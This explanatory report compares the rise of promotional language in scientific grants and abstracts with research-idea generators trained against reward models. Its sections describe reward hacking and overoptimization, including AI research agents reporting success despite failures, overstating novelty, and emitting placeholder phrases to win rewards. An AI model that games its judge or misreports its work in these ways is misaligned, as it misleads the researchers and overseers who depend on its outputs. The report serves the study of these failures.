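# Human scientific hype as a model for AI research generators trained against reward models, and where the comparison fails

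## What do an overselling scientist and a model trained to please a judge have in common?

Research generators are language models that produce research ideas, plans or whole papers. Developers have begun to train some of them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a high numerical reward. In chess or programming, the reward can come from the result, such as a won game or a program that passes its tests. A research idea has no result when someone first writes it down, so the reward comes from a second model, the judge (also called a reward model), which scores the idea roughly as experts or the wider research community would.

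Scientists, like models trained to please a judge, write for judges. Editors, referees and grant panels read a description of the work and decide whether to publish or fund it. Critics of science have long complained that this encourages hype, or presenting research as more novel, certain or important than its content supports, through wording, framing or selective emphasis. If the two situations are alike, the history of scientific hype gives some idea of what to expect from generators trained against judges. But "hype" suggests a motive, which a model may not have. "Inflation" is a more neutral word for a rise in how good work looks without a matching rise in how good it is, whether a person or a model produces it.

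### How a scientist learns to oversell

Once a scientist finishes a study, the results are fixed, but the scientist can still choose how to describe them. The abstract can open with the one dataset where the method did well, the title can name the general problem when the study only touched a special case, and "suggests" can become "shows". Hullman (2026) points out in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that reviewers lack the time and incentives to interrogate a submission fully. Their judgment therefore depends a good deal on how the manuscript describes the work, and an editor then accepts or rejects the paper.

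Acceptance matters beyond the single paper. Academic credit often depends on prestigious publications, citation counts and journal impact factors, according to *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood et al., 2025). The scientist notices which framing got a paper accepted and uses it again in the next one. Doctoral students learn the style from their supervisors, and colleagues copy the framing of papers that did well.

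Nobody in this loop has to intend to mislead anyone. In 2016 Smaldino and McElreath described the spread of bad science as natural selection driven by incentives, an account that *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) takes as one of its starting points. Habits that produce publications survive because the people with those habits get the jobs and train the next cohort. A lab can therefore end up writing in a style that selection favoured while believing everything in its abstracts.

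### How a generator learns to please a judge

The machine version goes like this:

1. The generator receives a prompt, for instance the title and abstract of a recent paper with a request for a follow-up idea, and samples several different answers.
2. The judge reads the answers and scores them.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group. It then takes a gradient step, a small adjustment of the generator's parameters that makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less so.
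4. The next prompt arrives and the cycle repeats.

Developers usually train the judge beforehand on examples of human verdicts, then use it as a frozen judge, meaning that its parameters stay the same while the generator trains against it.

The proxy reward is the judge's score, which training increases. The gold reward is the true quality of the research, which is what the developers want, or the best available stand-in for it. An idea that the judge rates highly but that would fail in the first week of lab work has a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Early in training the two tend to rise together, because the judge has learned something about good research and the generator's first attempts leave plenty to improve. Later, real improvements become harder to find, but the generator can still exploit the judge's mistakes. Overoptimization is the stage at which further increases in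 the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) breaks this down further, following a framework by Wang et al. (2026). Compression occurs when an evaluation replaces a rich objective with a restricted signal, as when a test suite checks only some of what a program should do. Compression alone does no harm, because a single number can in principle rank a set of outputs perfectly. Harm also requires amplification. Suppose the judge overrates ideas that mention a "unified framework", and the untrained generator uses the phrase once in a hundred ideas. The judge's error hardly matters at first, but training keeps the outputs that scored well, so the phrase spreads and the error becomes the normal case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the optimizer need not represent the judge's weakness, since retaining high-scoring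 outputs can be enough. This closely resembles the natural-selection account of bad science, and that resemblance is the main reason to take the comparison seriously.

### Scientific Judge: learning taste from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built both halves of such a system, a judge and a generator, and described them in enough detail for this report to use them as a running example. The training data for the judge, called Scientific Judge, come from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, which the team matched into 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at around the same time, but their citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30%. About 83% of the pairs are physics. The judge receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in text, and names the paper it predicts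 has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The version with 30 billion parameters reached 82.7% accuracy on held-out pairs. The same model scored 69.7% before this training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6%. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on labels it had not been trained on.

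| What decides the "better" paper | Pairs | Gap between the two papers | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same kind of papers as in training | 1,000 | at least 32 citations and 50% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | at least 12 or 32 citations, by field, and 50% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | median of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale | 76.8% | 88.5% |
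| Altmetric score for online attention | 599 | at least 96 points and 50% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | at least 24 citations and 75% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed a lot, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of submissions by average rating. So 88.5% is how often the judge can tell the papers reviewers rated highest from those they rated lowest. It is weak evidence of how well the judge does on the middle of the pile, where most real decisions fall. The citation tests also use wider gaps between papers than the training data did.

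Still, a model that learned only from citations can predict both what reviewers thought and which papers were discussed online. The charitable explanation is that quality drives citations, reviews and online attention alike. Good papers get good reviews, other scientists cite them, journalists and bloggers notice them, and the judge has learned to recognize them. Tong and colleagues lean toward this explanation and write of transferable patterns in community feedback.

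The less favorable explanation is that reviewers, citing authors and people on social media all react to the same surface features. They all see the title and abstract first, and a fashionable topic or a sweeping claim may appeal to each group. Altmetric counts mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents, and Tong and colleagues caution that it measures attention, not scientific quality. If the judge had learned to recognize only merit, its success at predicting online attention would be a little surprising.

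Two control tests partly address this. In one, both papers in each pair were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield (541 pairs). In the other, the two abstracts had closely matching topics (245 pairs). Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge's accuracy doesn't come only from recognizing famous groups or popular areas. But neither test varied the wording while holding the research fixed, so they don't show how much of the accuracy depends on presentation.

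Both explanations are probably partly right, and that is enough to cause trouble when the judge supplies a reward. Among real papers, ambitious abstracts tend to accompany ambitious work, because scientists have something to lose by writing an ambitious abstract about nothing. A judge can therefore rely on the abstract and be right most of the time. But a generator can produce the abstract without the work, and the judge's accuracy on real papers doesn't measure how well it will do in that case.

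### Turning verdicts into a reward

Tong and colleagues call their generator Scientific Thinker. It receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It runs no experiments. Because a single idea is hard to score in isolation, the team used a round-robin tournament: the generator writes eight ideas for the same paper, the judge compares every pair (28 contests), and the reward is each idea's win rate,

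$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j),$$

where $G = 8$ is the number of ideas and $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 if it loses. The judge's instructions ask which of two papers has the higher citation count, supposing that both came out at the same time. Neither paper exists.

This design has a consequence that is easy to miss. Every contest hands out exactly one win, so the average reward in a group is always one half. Eight brilliant ideas and eight dull ones get the same average. The training algorithm then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If the judge produces a clean ranking from first to eighth, the winner ends up about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, whether it won on a better experiment or on a better adjective. Where eight ideas hardly differ in substance, the wording has to decide, and the gradient step is as large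 as it would have been for a real improvement. (A conference that accepts a fixed share of its submissions puts authors in a similar position.)

The judge in the tournament was the smaller version, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy, and the team used it to train generators of 4 and 30 billion parameters. Other language models judged the trained generators better than their untrained versions in most comparisons, but Tong and colleagues list the lack of any experimental test as a limitation. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) uses much the same method, training a generator with a reward model that was trained on citations.

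### Judges trained on experts' ratings

Citations record what scientists think only indirectly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists directly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, and their model is the closest thing so far to a judge of expert preference at scale. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. In response, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it.

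From these ratings the team made pairs (this scientist rated idea A above idea B on novelty) and trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Bradley–Terry objective. In a Bradley–Terry model each idea gets a number $r$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Bao and colleagues added a term that accounts for the size of the gap in ratings. The biology version then agreed with held-out human preferences in 69% of pairs on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version agreed in 64%, 62% and 67%. The best general-purpose reward model they tried was near chance, at 49% to 55%.

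Bao and colleagues compare the model's 69% agreement with the expert to that among human reviewers, whose preferences between two conference submissions agreed 61.0% of the time. The comparison is useful, though the papers, fields and task all differ from the ones the model faced. A judge that is as consistent as peer review still disagrees with the expert on about a third of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human ratings, and a generator gains nothing by optimizing for it. The disagreement that matters is systematic and comes from features that reliably raise the model's score but have nothing to do with how good the idea is.

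The survey also gives a hint about how a generator might exaggerate. Scientists' willingness to adopt an idea rose much more with its perceived probability of being true (a coefficient of 0.31) than with its perceived novelty (0.12), and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. A generator trained on willingness to adopt might therefore learn to sound safe and familiar before it learned to sound revolutionary. A judge trained on citations could easily push it in another direction. "AI hype" may therefore differ between judges, and some of it may be hard to recognize as hype.

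Bao and colleagues used their model to evaluate ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also used judge models to train idea generators. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate judge on each person's ratings. On held-out pairs, the judges matched their own researcher's ordering in 76.6% and 80.0% of cases. (Three language models served as additional "researchers".) The team then froze each judge and trained a generator against it. They warn that a generator may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature, or claims of experiments that nobody ran. To partly address this, a separate model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the judge scores it. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes an earlier system, CycleResearcher, in which a reviewer model trained to mimic human scores supplies the reward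 for a model that writes manuscripts.

### The case for the comparison

The argument that human hype previews inflated claims by AI can be quite strong. A scientist and a generator each face an imperfect evaluator that judges the write-up before anyone knows the outcome. Its score depends partly on substance and partly on presentation, since the text is most of what it has. Presentation is easier to change. A scientist can write a bolder abstract in an afternoon, but a better result may take years. For a generator, moving from "may help" to "solves" is a small shift in word probabilities, while a better idea may need knowledge that the model lacks. So in both cases some of the improvement will go into presentation, even without any intent to deceive.

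The judge also learned from people. If grand claims win reviewers over, a model that predicts reviewers well will score grand claims highly. The comparison is therefore a close one, because the generator is trained against a copy of the evaluator that shaped the scientist.

Several authors have made parts of this argument. Hullman calls automated science evaluation a "high stakes reward design problem" and draws on the economics of principals and agents. A principal who cares about something hard to observe, such as scientific quality, has to reward observable proxies and should expect agents to shift their effort to those proxies from everything else. Her agents are human authors who face AI reviewers. The argument also applies to a generator if the direction of training takes the place of effort. A generator has no working hours to divide up, but each gradient step goes in one direction,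 and the reward alone sets that direction, apart from a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

Hullman goes further and claims that no AI reviewer can be immune to gaming, because no small, stable set of detectable signals captures scientific quality. She is responding to Baumann et al. (2026), who want a moratorium on AI-generated peer review until the systems pass empirical tests, including tests of resistance to gaming. Both sides agree that current AI reviewers can be gamed, but they disagree about whether this is a defect to fix before deployment or a permanent property to manage. The second view is more worrying if the reviewer supplies a training reward, because training pushes the model toward higher scores at every step, while an author games a reviewer only occasionally.

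*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recounts four attempts at autonomous research in which AI agents reported success despite clear failures and overstated the novelty and scope of their contributions. It likens this to "p-hacking and eureka-ing", where p-hacking means trying analyses until one comes out statistically significant. The behaviour resembles human overselling, but the resemblance tells us little about the mechanism. The project used language models as research agents without training them against a judge of research, so they could have picked up the habit from human papers in their training data or from general training to satisfy users. *Debate as Reward* (2026) is more relevant because its generator was trained for a reward on scientific ideas. It reports many forms of reward hacking, meaning high scores without the substance, including the output of incomplete placeholder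 phrases. A scientist would not submit those to a journal, which is a first sign that the analogy has limits.

### Where it could break

The comparison could fail in four places, and it isn't obvious in advance which way each of them cuts.

One difference is the strength of the pressure. Tong and colleagues' training run went once through 4,000 seed papers, producing 32,000 ideas and 112,000 pairwise verdicts. A scientist may receive a few hundred referee reports in a whole career. But the number of verdicts is a poor measure of pressure. A better measure is how far the outputs end up from where they started, and many small nudges can still add up to a modest change.

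Human reviewers can also learn to discount hype, meaning that they give a claim less weight because they expect exaggeration. A reviewer who has read "paradigm-shifting" forty times can start to ignore it, whereas a frozen judge gives the phrase the same credit throughout training. Bao and colleagues make the related point that a model can absorb experts' current taste, but that the practice by which taste evolves is much harder to capture. Developers can update a judge between training runs, though. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a model that assesses proposals. A "teacher" model uses evidence that emerged after the proposal to revise the assessor's written scoring rules. In the paper's example, a high novelty score turns out to rest on unsupported claims of novelty, and the teacher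 can then revise the rules to require more evidence for that score.

Replication is the third. Other scientists can try to repeat a published finding, and sometimes they publicly fail to. In Tong and colleagues' setup nobody carries out any of the ideas, so a bad idea's reward is never lowered because it failed in practice. This difference might change, and might even come to favour the machines. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* argues that the drift towards bad science depends on how much effort verification takes. It also argues that earlier accounts treated the human capacity for checking as fixed, and that AI could make checking much easier.

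Finally, scientists have reputations to protect, because they sign their papers and a reviewer may remember the previous one. The judge in the tournament sees two titles and two abstracts without names, and an overblown idea in one group of eight does not count against ideas in the next group. The developers do have reputations at risk, but they also choose the judge.

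## How much hype is there in science, and does it pay?

Comparing scientists with research generators requires a measure of hype among scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, keeps an archive of the projects it has funded since 1985. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) counted adjectives in all 901,717 abstracts in the archive up to 2020.

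They began with the 1,888 adjectives whose frequency differed significantly between 1985 and 2020. A linguist and a biomedical researcher then read samples of sentences from 2020 and asked whether the writer could have dropped the adjective, or swapped it for a neutral one, without losing information. If more than 30% of a word's uses were promotional, the word went on the list. The final list had 139 words, among them "critical", "innovative" and "stellar".

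Of the 139 promotional adjectives on the list, 130 became more common, together gaining 7,690 occurrences per million words, while the other nine lost 686. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 6,000 per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, slightly more than double. Adjectives made up about 10.4% of the text in both years, so applicants mostly replaced plain adjectives with promotional ones rather than adding more. Roughly one adjective in 17 was on the list in 1985, compared with one in eight in 2020.

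A larger figure, from Millar and colleagues, is a mean increase of 1,378%. It averages the percentage changes of individual words, so a word that barely appeared in 1985 counts as much as "novel". "Sustainable", for example, appeared once in 1985 and rose by 25,157%. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, later describe the finding as an increase of over 1,300% in promotional words per million, which would mean their overall frequency rose fourteenfold.

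Published papers show a similar trend. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, searched 2,394,480 journal abstracts from NIH-funded research for the same 139 words. Use of 133 of them rose, by 5,335 occurrences per million in total, and for 128 words the trend correlated with the trend in applications. Millar and colleagues suggest that scientists reuse the wording of a successful application when they write up the results. That is plausible, but they compared each year's papers with the same year's applications, and two trends that both rise for 35 years will correlate whatever the cause. The NIH's announcements also use 138 of the 139 words, so scientists may be copying the wording from them in both applications and papers.

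Growth has been much slower in some fields. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, found that the average abstract in 18 orthopaedic journals went from 1.1 listed words in 1985 to 2.6 in 2020, but the abstracts also became longer. The frequency of listed words rose by 913 per million, or about 11% of the starting level of about 8,500 per million implied by the paper's percentages for each word category. Novelty words became slightly rarer.

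### After the AI writing tools arrived

The NIH figures end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) counted the same 139 words in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. Hype rose in all 23 fields studied, and the rise sped up markedly from 2023. Computer science overtook business as the field with the most hype.

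To see whether AI tools were responsible, Cunningham and colleagues scored each abstract on its use of 300 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "underscores". In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of recent abstracts with the highest scores contained about 30% more hype than the quarter with the lowest. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.51 in medicine.

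Some of that gap arises because "groundbreaking" is both one of the ten strongest AI markers and on the hype list. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates AI use in grant proposals to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and its estimates hardly changed when promotional words were left out (correlations of 0.95 to 0.97). AI-written text is therefore recognizable without its hype, and the overlap may not matter much for Cunningham and colleagues either. A bigger problem is that authors who rely on AI may be the ones who would have oversold their work anyway.

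Whatever the cause, papers written after 2022 are a poor guide to what scientists do unaided. The cleanest human baseline is the older one.

### Does hype win grants?

An archive of successful applications can't show whether hype helped them succeed. Peng and colleagues obtained the full text of both funded and rejected applications. These included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 2,649 applications to the NIH and 561 to the NSF from one research university. They calculated the percentage of words in each application that were among the 139 hype words (the median was about 1%), then used a regression to test whether this percentage predicted the funding decision. The regression controlled for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender, and for features of the application such as its length and readability.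 Peng and colleagues had less information about the NIH and NSF applicants.

At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each additional percentage point of promotional words in an application was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The predicted chance of success rose from 11% for the least promotional applications to 21% for the most promotional. The coefficient for the NIH and NSF applications implies 34% higher odds per point.

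A percentage point is a big step, though, since it doubles the typical amount of hype. Qiu and colleagues, who studied only the biomedical applications, give a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. By the Novo Nordisk coefficient, an application one standard deviation more promotional than average has about 16% higher odds, which would turn a 17% chance of funding into 19%. The raw difference is smaller still. Funded biomedical applications to the foundation contained 1.02% promotional words and rejected ones 0.98%, which in a text of 2,800 words is about one extra word. (Qiu and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.47 and 1.51 for the two funders, but they share most of their team with the earlier study and used the same foundation's applications from the same years, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

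Hype may help applications win funding, or people with better ideas may describe them more warmly. Peng and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They found that applications with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty. Funded projects with more promotional applications also led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for an application with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for one with 2%.

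I don't think either settles the matter.

The novelty score did not predict funding, so it can't explain why the more promotional applications won funding. Someone who can persuade a grant panel to fund a project can probably also persuade a journal editor to publish the paper.

The controls make it less likely that the association arises because famous applicants both write more boldly and win more often. Qiu and colleagues found that the odds ratio did not shrink when they took the applicant's record into account. But no control captures how good the idea was or how skilled the applicant was at writing applications, and that skill could produce both the expected vocabulary and a more convincing research plan.

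In a computer experiment, Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms chosen at random from a vetted list, so that a "revolutionary innovation" became a "different innovation". They repeated this 100 times for each application and used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to rate how positive the sentences sounded. Replacing every promotional word significantly lowered the score for 88% of the NSF applications and 92% of the NIH ones.

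This sounds like causal evidence, but no reviewer read the altered applications. The result shows that a model trained to detect positive language gives lower scores to text without positive words. A further check even counts against the proposed mechanism. If hype worked by making an application sound positive, the positivity score should help to predict funding. Once Peng and colleagues included the percentage of promotional words in the regression, it didn't. (The score is noisy, since the human raters who labelled its training sentences agreed on only 66% to 76% of them, so this isn't decisive either.)

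Both teams call for causal tests. A better experiment would give reviewers content-preserving rewrites, which change an application's presentation but not its methods or results. For a judge trained on funding decisions, however, it hardly matters whether promotional wording causes success or only correlates with it, since the wording would help predict the decision either way.

Even a small advantage for promotional language could explain its growth since 1985. In the NIH sample, successful applications contained about 0.03 percentage points more promotional words than the average application. If everyone copied the previous year's winners, the average would rise by that much each year, or by about 1.1 points over 35 years. The actual rise in NIH abstracts was about 0.7 points. This calculation is rough because it applies figures from one university's full applications to a national archive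 of abstracts, and nobody has shown that applicants copy winners that closely. But it fits the natural-selection account of bad science, in which a weak preference has a large effect if it persists long enough.

### What word counts get wrong

A word count treats every use of "novel" as hype. In *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), three annotators judged 50 sentences from recent NIH abstracts for each of 11 novelty adjectives. They found 36% of the uses of "novel" and 34% of the uses of "first" promotional, compared with 82% for "innovative" and 100% for "groundbreaking". The last figure is partly true by definition, because the annotation guidelines list "groundbreaking" as an exaggeration. The result for "novel" matters most, because its use rose more than that of any other word in the NIH applications and accounts for about a seventh of the total increase.

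Other words have technical meanings. A "robust" estimator tolerates violations of its assumptions, and a "significant" result in a journal abstract is usually statistically significant. Halvorson and colleagues repeated their count without "significant", "systematic" and "rigorous", and the number of listed words per abstract still rose from 0.9 to 2.0. So technical uses alone don't explain the increase, at least in orthopaedics.

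Changes in word fashion are harder to correct for. In NIH applications "important" and "major" became rarer while "critical" and "key" became more common, and a scientist who writes "critical" today may mean no more than a predecessor meant by "important". Linguists call this loss of force through overuse semantic bleaching. The list may also exaggerate the trend. Millar and colleagues judged the words by how applicants used them in 2020, so the list would exclude a word that promoted research in 1985 but has since become neutral. It would also exclude a promotional word whose frequency stayed the same. "Excellent" is missing, although they mark it as hype in one of their example sentences.

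Counts of promotional words probably miss the more serious hype. A paper can report the one outcome that improved and leave out the four that didn't, drop "in mice" from its title, or change "might cause" to "causes", all without using a promotional adjective. Halvorson and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three psychiatry papers overstated a treatment's effectiveness in the abstract, compared with the full text. NIH applicants have become more confident as well as more enthusiastic. Millar and colleagues cite a separate analysis of applications in which words such as "perhaps" and "possibly" declined while "demonstrate" and "establish" became more common.

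None of these counts measures inflation directly, because none compares the language with the quality of the research. Some science in 2020 really was larger in scale than anything possible in 1985.

### How fast hype grew, and whether it has a ceiling

Machine learning is a faster-moving case. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found that promotional language in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100 between 2015 and 2024. The fields are easier to compare by yearly growth, although the word lists differ slightly.

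| Abstracts | Period | Promotional words per million | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded NIH applications | 1985–2020 | about 6,000 to 13,000 | 2.2% |
| Orthopaedic journals | 1985–2020 | about 8,500 to 9,400 | 0.3% |
| NeurIPS papers | 2015–2024 | 11,000 to 16,900 | 4.9% |

Hype doubles in a little over 30 years at the NIH rate and in about 15 years at the NeurIPS rate. However, the last two years of the NeurIPS record include papers written with AI tools, and Rangarajan and Krishnan find that the gap between machine learning and other fields widened after 2022.

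The share of NIH abstracts with at least one listed promotional word rose from 72% to 97%, so it can't go much higher. But an abstract counts the same whether it contains one such word or ten. The density of promotional words shows no comparable limit, and in NeurIPS abstracts it has already passed the level that NIH abstracts reached in 2020. Individual words seem to wear out, as "important" did in applications, but writers replace them.

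The funding data show no ceiling either. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the predicted chance of success kept rising up to the most promotional applications. But very few applicants went far beyond the norm. When Peng and colleagues excluded NIH and NSF applications with less than 0.15% or more than 2.1% promotional words, they lost only 26 out of 3,210. Reviewers might well reject an application in which 5% of the words were promotional, but there are hardly any such applications to test this on.

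## How much harder does training push than a scientific career?

Promotional language in funded NIH abstracts doubled over about 35 years, while a reward model can score a research generator's outputs more than 100,000 times in a single training run. Comparing the two processes requires a measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far a process moves the outputs from where they started.

### Measuring the push

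The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the same model before training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

For each output the trained model produces, we calculate how many times more probable training has made it and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs, measured in nats. If training leaves the model unchanged, the divergence is 0. If training has made every output the model now writes five times as probable, the divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats.

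The generator described earlier used the phrase "unified framework" in one idea out of a hundred. If training made the phrase appear in half of all ideas and changed nothing else, the divergence would be 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), which is also about 1.6 nats. If the phrase appeared in every idea, the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

Pressure doesn't have to involve training. In best-of-n, a developer draws n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the judge ranks every possible output without ties, and let $u$ be an output's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An output survives only if it beats the other $n-1$, which makes it $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

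$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Selection rule | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 |
| Best of 5 | 0.81 |
| Top fifth of one large pool | 1.61 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 |

A panel that funds one grant application in five does something similar. If it funds the best of every five, the formula gives log 5 − 4/5, or about 0.81 nats. If it ranks one large pool and funds the top fifth, the figure is about 1.61 nats, because a weak application can no longer win by being grouped with four weaker ones. Both figures assume that the panel follows its ranking exactly, and any randomness would lower them. Funding decisions change how applicants write next year only if the applicants learn from the results, whereas training changes the model directly.

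Little of the panel's push was toward hype. In the biomedical applications that Qiu and colleagues studied, funded applications were only about 0.08 standard deviations more promotional than the average one, with one standard deviation being about 0.4 percentage points. For two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$, which here is about 0.003 nats. That is less than half a percent of the panel's total push of 0.81 nats. The rest was toward everything else the panel responded to, including good ideas.

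The divergence grows with the square of the distance, though, so small pushes in the same direction add up quickly. The rise in NIH abstracts from 1985 to 2020, about 0.7 percentage points, is roughly 1.75 of the same standard deviations, or 1.5 nats. This estimate is probably too high, because the standard deviation comes from whole applications, and abstracts are shorter and vary more. Picking the most promotional of a dozen drafts every time applies about 1.5 nats of pressure. A developer can apply four times as much in an afternoon by generating 1,000 ideas and keeping the one the judge scores highest, although how much of that pressure would affect the wording depends on the judge.

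### How quality responds to pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of how optimization pressure affects quality. The team worked with GPT-3-era models that answered ordinary instructions, and replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores counted as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, then optimized answers against them by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Since the large model could score any answer, they could see when the smaller models' scores diverged from the gold reward.

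With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the early pressure helps and $\beta$ how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce the gain, and their values differ between methods. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The judge's own score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, so a developer who looks only at that score won't see the decline.

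Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to outputs that leave the range the judge learned from. In their example, a judge may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the judge's scores aren't enough to cause a decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, a higher score still means higher expected quality, but the gain is smaller than it appears. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any gain in score is real on average.

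Promotional language could easily cause the same problem in research ideas. Promotional words make up as much as 5% of the text in almost no grant applications, so a reward model trained on those applications would have very few such examples, and its scores for text that promotional would be unreliable.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the generator near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It only made the model settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would. They caution that this result may depend on training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can limit the damage from a flawed judge but can't steer the generator from inflation towards real improvement.

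Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in quality, which makes it harder to compare scientists with generators. A model can drift in ways that don't affect the judge's score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. They also doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds near zero, where its slope is infinite, and 0.81 nats is fairly close to zero. So we can't place a grant panel on their curve to tell whether science has passed its peak.

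### How much pressure can a judge support?

A judge trained on more data should tolerate more pressure, but the 2022 curves don't specify how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer. If the judge learned from $M$ pairwise comparisons and the generator may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

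$$\Theta\left(\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

The upper limit is the lower of two limits, one set by the number of nats and the other by the data. Suppose the quality of possible outputs follows a bell curve. Moving the average output $x$ standard deviations up the curve takes at least $x^2/2$ nats, so $K$ nats can move it at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and even someone who knew the exact quality of each could do no better than pick the best. The best of $2M$ draws from the curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean.

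Tong and colleagues used citations to train Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs, so log M is about 13.5. The upper limit is then 5.3 standard deviations of quality in the most favorable case. Aouad and colleagues' best procedure would reach about 3.8 if their large-sample formula applies at this size.

Extra data adds very little because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs would raise the gain by 2.5%, and doubling the gain would take about 2.7 × 10²³ pairs. A judge trained on 25,000 comparisons, roughly the number of rating sets that Bao and colleagues collected from scientists, could support 87% as much gain as one trained on 720,341, if the constants were the same. A small set of careful expert judgments may therefore be better for training a judge than a huge set of citation counts.

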